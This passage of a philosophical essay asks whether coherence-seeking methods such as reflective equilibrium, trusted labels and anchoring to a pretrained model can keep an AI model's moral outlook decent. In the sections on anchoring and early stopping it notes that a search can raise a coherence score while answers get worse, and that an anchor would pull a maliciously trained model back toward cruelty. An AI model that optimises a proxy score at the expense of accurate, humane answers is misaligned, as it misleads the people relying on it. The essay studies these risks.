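Peter Singer calls the wide method "close to vacuous", because whenever a critic identifies a source of error, its defenders add the criticism to the list of things a person should consider. Scanlon largely accepts this, but thinks the method is still useful because it doesn't let anyone declare a class of judgments justified, or exclude one, before the process begins. If so, whatever stops the killer has to come from the judgments and arguments that go into the process.

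### How much should the starting point count?

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun made the role of the starting point explicit in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). In simplified form, their model gives a person's judgments and theory the following score:

score = a × fit + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Fit measures how well a person's theory accounts for her current judgments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences, and faithfulness is higher when she has kept more of her initial judgments. The weights on these three, a, s and f, add up to one. She alternately adjusts her theory to her judgments and her judgments to her theory until neither changes.

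Suppose a woman starts with ordinary, decent judgments about when it is wrong to hurt people. The table uses invented scores to compare three outlooks she might end up with. Any weight not given to faithfulness is split equally between fit and systematicity.

| Outlook | Fit | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total if f = 0 | Total if f = 1/3 | Total if f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several separate duties | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
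| Always reduce suffering | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Always increase suffering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

When faithfulness to her initial judgments has no weight, those judgments affect only where her search begins. The cruel principle then ties with the kind principle of reducing suffering, and both rank above the untidy set of separate duties that most people accept. Any positive weight breaks the tie in favour of the kind principle, and a weight above 0.6 puts the set of duties first.

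Michael DePaul defends a version of reflective equilibrium that gives initial judgments no priority, so that a person can undergo a moral conversion, for instance after reading Marx or Nietzsche. This would allow a slaveholder to reject everything he grew up believing, but also a kind person to become cruel. Catherine Elgin prefers to give initial judgments a modest presumption in their favour, because beliefs can fit together merely because someone has ignored whatever conflicts with them.

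But if we applied the same model to Caligula, who starts with cruel judgments, the cruel principle would also get the maximum score for faithfulness, and its total would be 1 whatever the weights. Faithfulness therefore helps only those who start out decent. A developer would presumably use the pretrained model's first answers as the initial judgments. Those seem mostly decent, so adding faithfulness would probably help, though it would also protect any ugly judgments among them.

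### A premise about suffering

The developer could instead build in a premise, such as that anyone's suffering counts against the act that causes it. Her program would then treat any answer that denied this as a contradiction.

Caligula and the egoist would fail if they answered candidly, since both deny the premise. Hare's Nazi could pass by admitting that his victims' suffering counts against killing them but saying that his ideal counts for more. Someone who lets 100,000 people die for a tiny chance of saving humanity's future could also pass, since she may care a great deal about suffering. To exclude these two, the developer would have to specify how much suffering counts and what can outweigh it, which would mean writing a large part of a moral theory.

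Caligula can deny the premise without contradicting himself, so anyone who relies on it has to defend it by appealing to more than consistency. Realists can say that it is true whatever anyone values, and some think it needs no further defense. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao quotes W. D. Ross, who held that our basic duties are as self-evident as mathematical axioms to anyone who is mature enough and pays sufficient attention. Ross could say that Caligula isn't mature enough, but Caligula knows the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning, so the maturity he lacks would have to be partly moral.

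A Humean constructivist would say the premise follows from the values of the developer and of almost everyone who will use the model. That gives the developer a good reason to include it, but if Caligula were the developer, he would have just as good a reason to leave it out.

An expressivist can say that Caligula is wrong to reject the premise, because she is judging him by her own plans, as Gibbard does. If asked to justify that judgment, she will appeal to her other plans and attitudes, and she doesn't think anyone could do more.

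Shelly Kagan offers a premise that appears to assume less, rejecting what he calls "dangling distinctions". As Zhao explains, Kagan imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about when to help someone being whipped follow the victim's skin colour. Discovering this pattern doesn't justify it. Kagan thinks the slaveholder also needs a more general distinction that explains why skin colour matters, and there isn't one.

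The same demand would also challenge Hare's Nazi. If he explains his ideal with false claims about Jews, evidence can refute them. But explanations have to stop somewhere, and he may say that his distinction is basic, just as a utilitarian can't derive the importance of suffering from anything deeper. Caligula hardly needs to reply, because he draws only one distinction, between more suffering and less, which the utilitarian also draws.

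### A few trusted answers

The encyclopedia describes Alice Baderin's proposal that political philosophers test their theories against the public's judgments about particular cases, partly because a philosopher's own judgments may already reflect her theory. A developer can do something similar by labelling a few questions with answers she trusts and keeping those answers fixed while the search changes the rest.

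A single label is enough to distinguish an outlook from its exact reverse. In the example with five questions, one monstrous outlook was more coherent than any of the sixteen humane ones. If the question about torture is labeled "no", that rules out the monstrous outlook and leaves the humane ones equally likely.

The useful labels, though, are on questions where monstrous and decent outlooks differ, so she needs some idea of which monstrous outlooks to look for. Suppose she labels only the question about eating meat, and answers "yes". That rules out half the humane outlooks but not the monstrous one, so the monstrous one's share of the probability rises from 10% to 18%. If she answered "yes" to all four hard questions, its share would reach 64%.

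She should also keep the labelled answers fixed, rather than just rewarding the search for matching them. In the method that Qiu and colleagues analyse for learning from N labels, the best set of answers is the one with the highest value of:

share of labels matched − √[(2K + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)]

Here K is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, and δ is the chance that the method's guarantee fails. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and δ is 1%. A decent outlook that takes 20 bits and matches every label scores 0.845. A monstrous outlook that takes 10 bits and matches every label except the one about torture scores 0.880. The monstrous outlook scores higher because the formula gives a mistake about torture the same weight as any other, and one mistake in 1,000 lowers the score less than 10 extra bits do.

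Fixing the labelled answers prevents this, but it doesn't rule out an outlook that matches all of them, whatever that outlook implies about other cases. Qiu and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong such an outlook can be, provided that the labels are correct and the developer chose the questions at random. If an outlook takes 10 bits to describe and matches all 1,000 labels, then with 99% confidence it is right about at least 88% of the questions the developer could have chosen, though its errors on the remaining 12% could include approving of a great deal of cruelty.

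A model that shared the outlook of Hare's Nazi would be wrong about only 38 of the 8,094 human-rights statements that Alizadeh and colleagues used. If a developer labelled 100 of the statements at random, she would miss all 38 about 62% of the time. She would need more than 600 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one. She could do better by labelling one statement about each of the 213 groups, but this wouldn't reveal a model that hated a group missing from her list. And outside a benchmark, nobody has a complete list of moral questions to sample from.

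The labels also have to be right. A developer in Virginia in 1850 could have found plenty of people to label questions about slavery, and many of them would have been completely confident in wrong answers.

### Staying close to the starting model

If the starting model is mostly decent, the developer could try to keep it from changing much. Qiu and colleagues did this in their mathematics experiments by drawing half of the new answers from the original model's predictions. They compare this to the common training technique of penalising a model for departing from its original probabilities.

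The anchor would help in the five-question example. Once the search has reached the monstrous outlook with β at 8, the model has only a 1% chance of changing its answer about torture to "no" each time the question comes up. With the anchor, the chance is about 50%, because half the draws ignore the other answers and the original model nearly always answers "no". But the anchor works by repeating the original model's answers. If that model was already cruel to one group of people, or someone had trained it to be malicious, the anchor would pull answers back towards cruelty.

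The anchor also didn't fully solve the problem of over-optimisation, where a search makes answers more coherent but worse. In the best setting Qiu and colleagues tried, a small model's accuracy on the problems it was working on rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over forty rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round, typically around the twentieth, averaged 45.9%. Some of this difference is luck, because picking the best of forty rounds favours lucky ones, but the developer would still like to stop near the peak.

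Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early when accuracy, or some other desirable property, starts to decline. They could see the decline because they had the correct answers. They couldn't have seen it from the coherence score, which can keep improving during over-optimisation. To stop at the right time on moral questions, a developer needs another check, such as trusted labels kept out of the search or people who read the answers after each round. Early stopping therefore depends on the same moral judgments as labelling. If her test questions are all about promises and politeness, she won't notice that the model's answers about prisoners are getting worse.

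Qiu and colleagues also warn that asking too many questions on a narrow subject about which the model has seen few labelled examples can do arbitrarily large damage to accuracy. Someone who gave a model thousands of moral questions and a handful of trusted answers might be in this position. Qiu and colleagues think this over-optimisation doesn't harm alignment, because they see alignment as something the search itself carries out. That is hard to accept for moral questions, where a model that wrongly says it is fine to burn prisoners is both inaccurate and misaligned.

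A more ambitious option is to start from a better model. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues respond to critics who care about properties other than truthfulness, such as readability or good values. They say a developer can choose a prior with the traits she wants. If she had a model with good values, searching for coherence could help extend those values to new questions. But she would first need to know how to make and recognise such a model, which is most of the original problem.

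Changing the prior may also have a drawback. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested whether models that people rated more highly gave more coherent answers to open-ended research questions. As the prior models got larger, the link between ratings and coherence changed most favourably for priors that had only been pretrained, and least favourably for chat models trained on human preferences. This is weak evidence, because the experiment compared only eight models' answers and used popularity as a proxy for truth, but it suggests that training a prior to please people can make coherence a worse guide to accuracy.

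### Why an anti-realist might still want coherence

Even if the content of a decent outlook has to come from somewhere else, Zhao thinks realists have a natural reason to care about coherence. Two students who hand in identical essays probably worked together, because it would be a great coincidence if each had written the same essay alone. In the same way, if injuring people, breaking promises and repaying kindness with neglect are all wrong, a single explanation, perhaps that they all cause suffering, makes the pattern less of a coincidence than a list of unrelated duties would. Ten unrelated duties could produce any of 1,024 patterns of right and wrong, while a single principle produces only one.

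This reasoning assumes there are moral facts to explain. Zhao includes facts that depend on people's minds, so some constructivists could use the reasoning too. Expressivists would find it harder to use, because it requires degrees of confidence in moral claims. Disapproval can be stronger or weaker, but its strength seems to reflect how wrong an act is, rather than how sure someone is that it is wrong. Zhao also denies that anti-realists can defend simple theories as more convenient. People make most everyday moral judgments without effort, while applying a simple theory such as utilitarianism may require working out the consequences of a dozen acts.

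Carlsmith rejects two common anti-realist reasons for being consistent before offering his own. Some anti-realists say that they just happen to like being consistent. Carlsmith replies that this preference would have to compete with their concern about things like death and oppression, and that it is hard to see why it should ever win. Others point out that incoherent people can lose money to a clever trader. Carlsmith suspects that this rarely happens, and that someone who wanted more money or power might do better to practise public speaking.

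Outright contradiction is different, because a person can't choose it however little she cares about consistency. She can't both buy a suit and not buy it. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of more general policies, such as giving everyone equal consideration and being especially helpful to one's friends. Someone who claims to follow both is wrong about what she does.

One reason to look for inconsistencies is to find out which ways of living are possible. Another, in Carlsmith's second essay, is to find out what one is like. He imagines a man who owns male slaves but believes he treats all men equally. Through philosophy, this man can learn that his picture of himself is false. That doesn't yet require him to free anyone, because he could correct the picture by admitting that he doesn't believe in equality.

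The third reason is to choose what to be. In Carlsmith's main example, you are eating pork chops when a friend describes a man who keeps his dog in a cramped metal crate, beats it, and plans to slit its throat and eat it. You are horrified. You remember that farms treat pigs in much the same way, but you feel nothing. You wonder whether you only care about animals with soft fur, but the thought of a hippo in a crate upsets you too. Eventually you find a theory that fits your reactions, which is that you care about the animals your culture has taught you to care about.

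You could stop there and finish your dinner, with an accurate and coherent description of yourself. Carlsmith suggests looking at the dog again and asking what upset you. Perhaps it was the suffering, and the pig is suffering too. Both descriptions might fit what you have felt so far, and he thinks you help settle which is true by deciding what to do about the pork chop. An anti-realist could come to accept a premise about suffering this way, partly by discovering what she cares about and partly by choosing it.

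Carlsmith doesn't claim that this kind of self-examination must always come first, since it takes time from other things that matter. He also admits that anti-realists find it harder than realists do to explain what it means to get ethics right, especially when they think about a concentration camp.

Caligula could follow all of this advice. He could make sure that his aims were possible, see exactly what he was doing to the world, sit beside a burning prisoner and pay close attention, and still carry on. Carlsmith believes that such attention can change what a person cares about. It might change what Caligula cares about, but the argument doesn't imply that it must.
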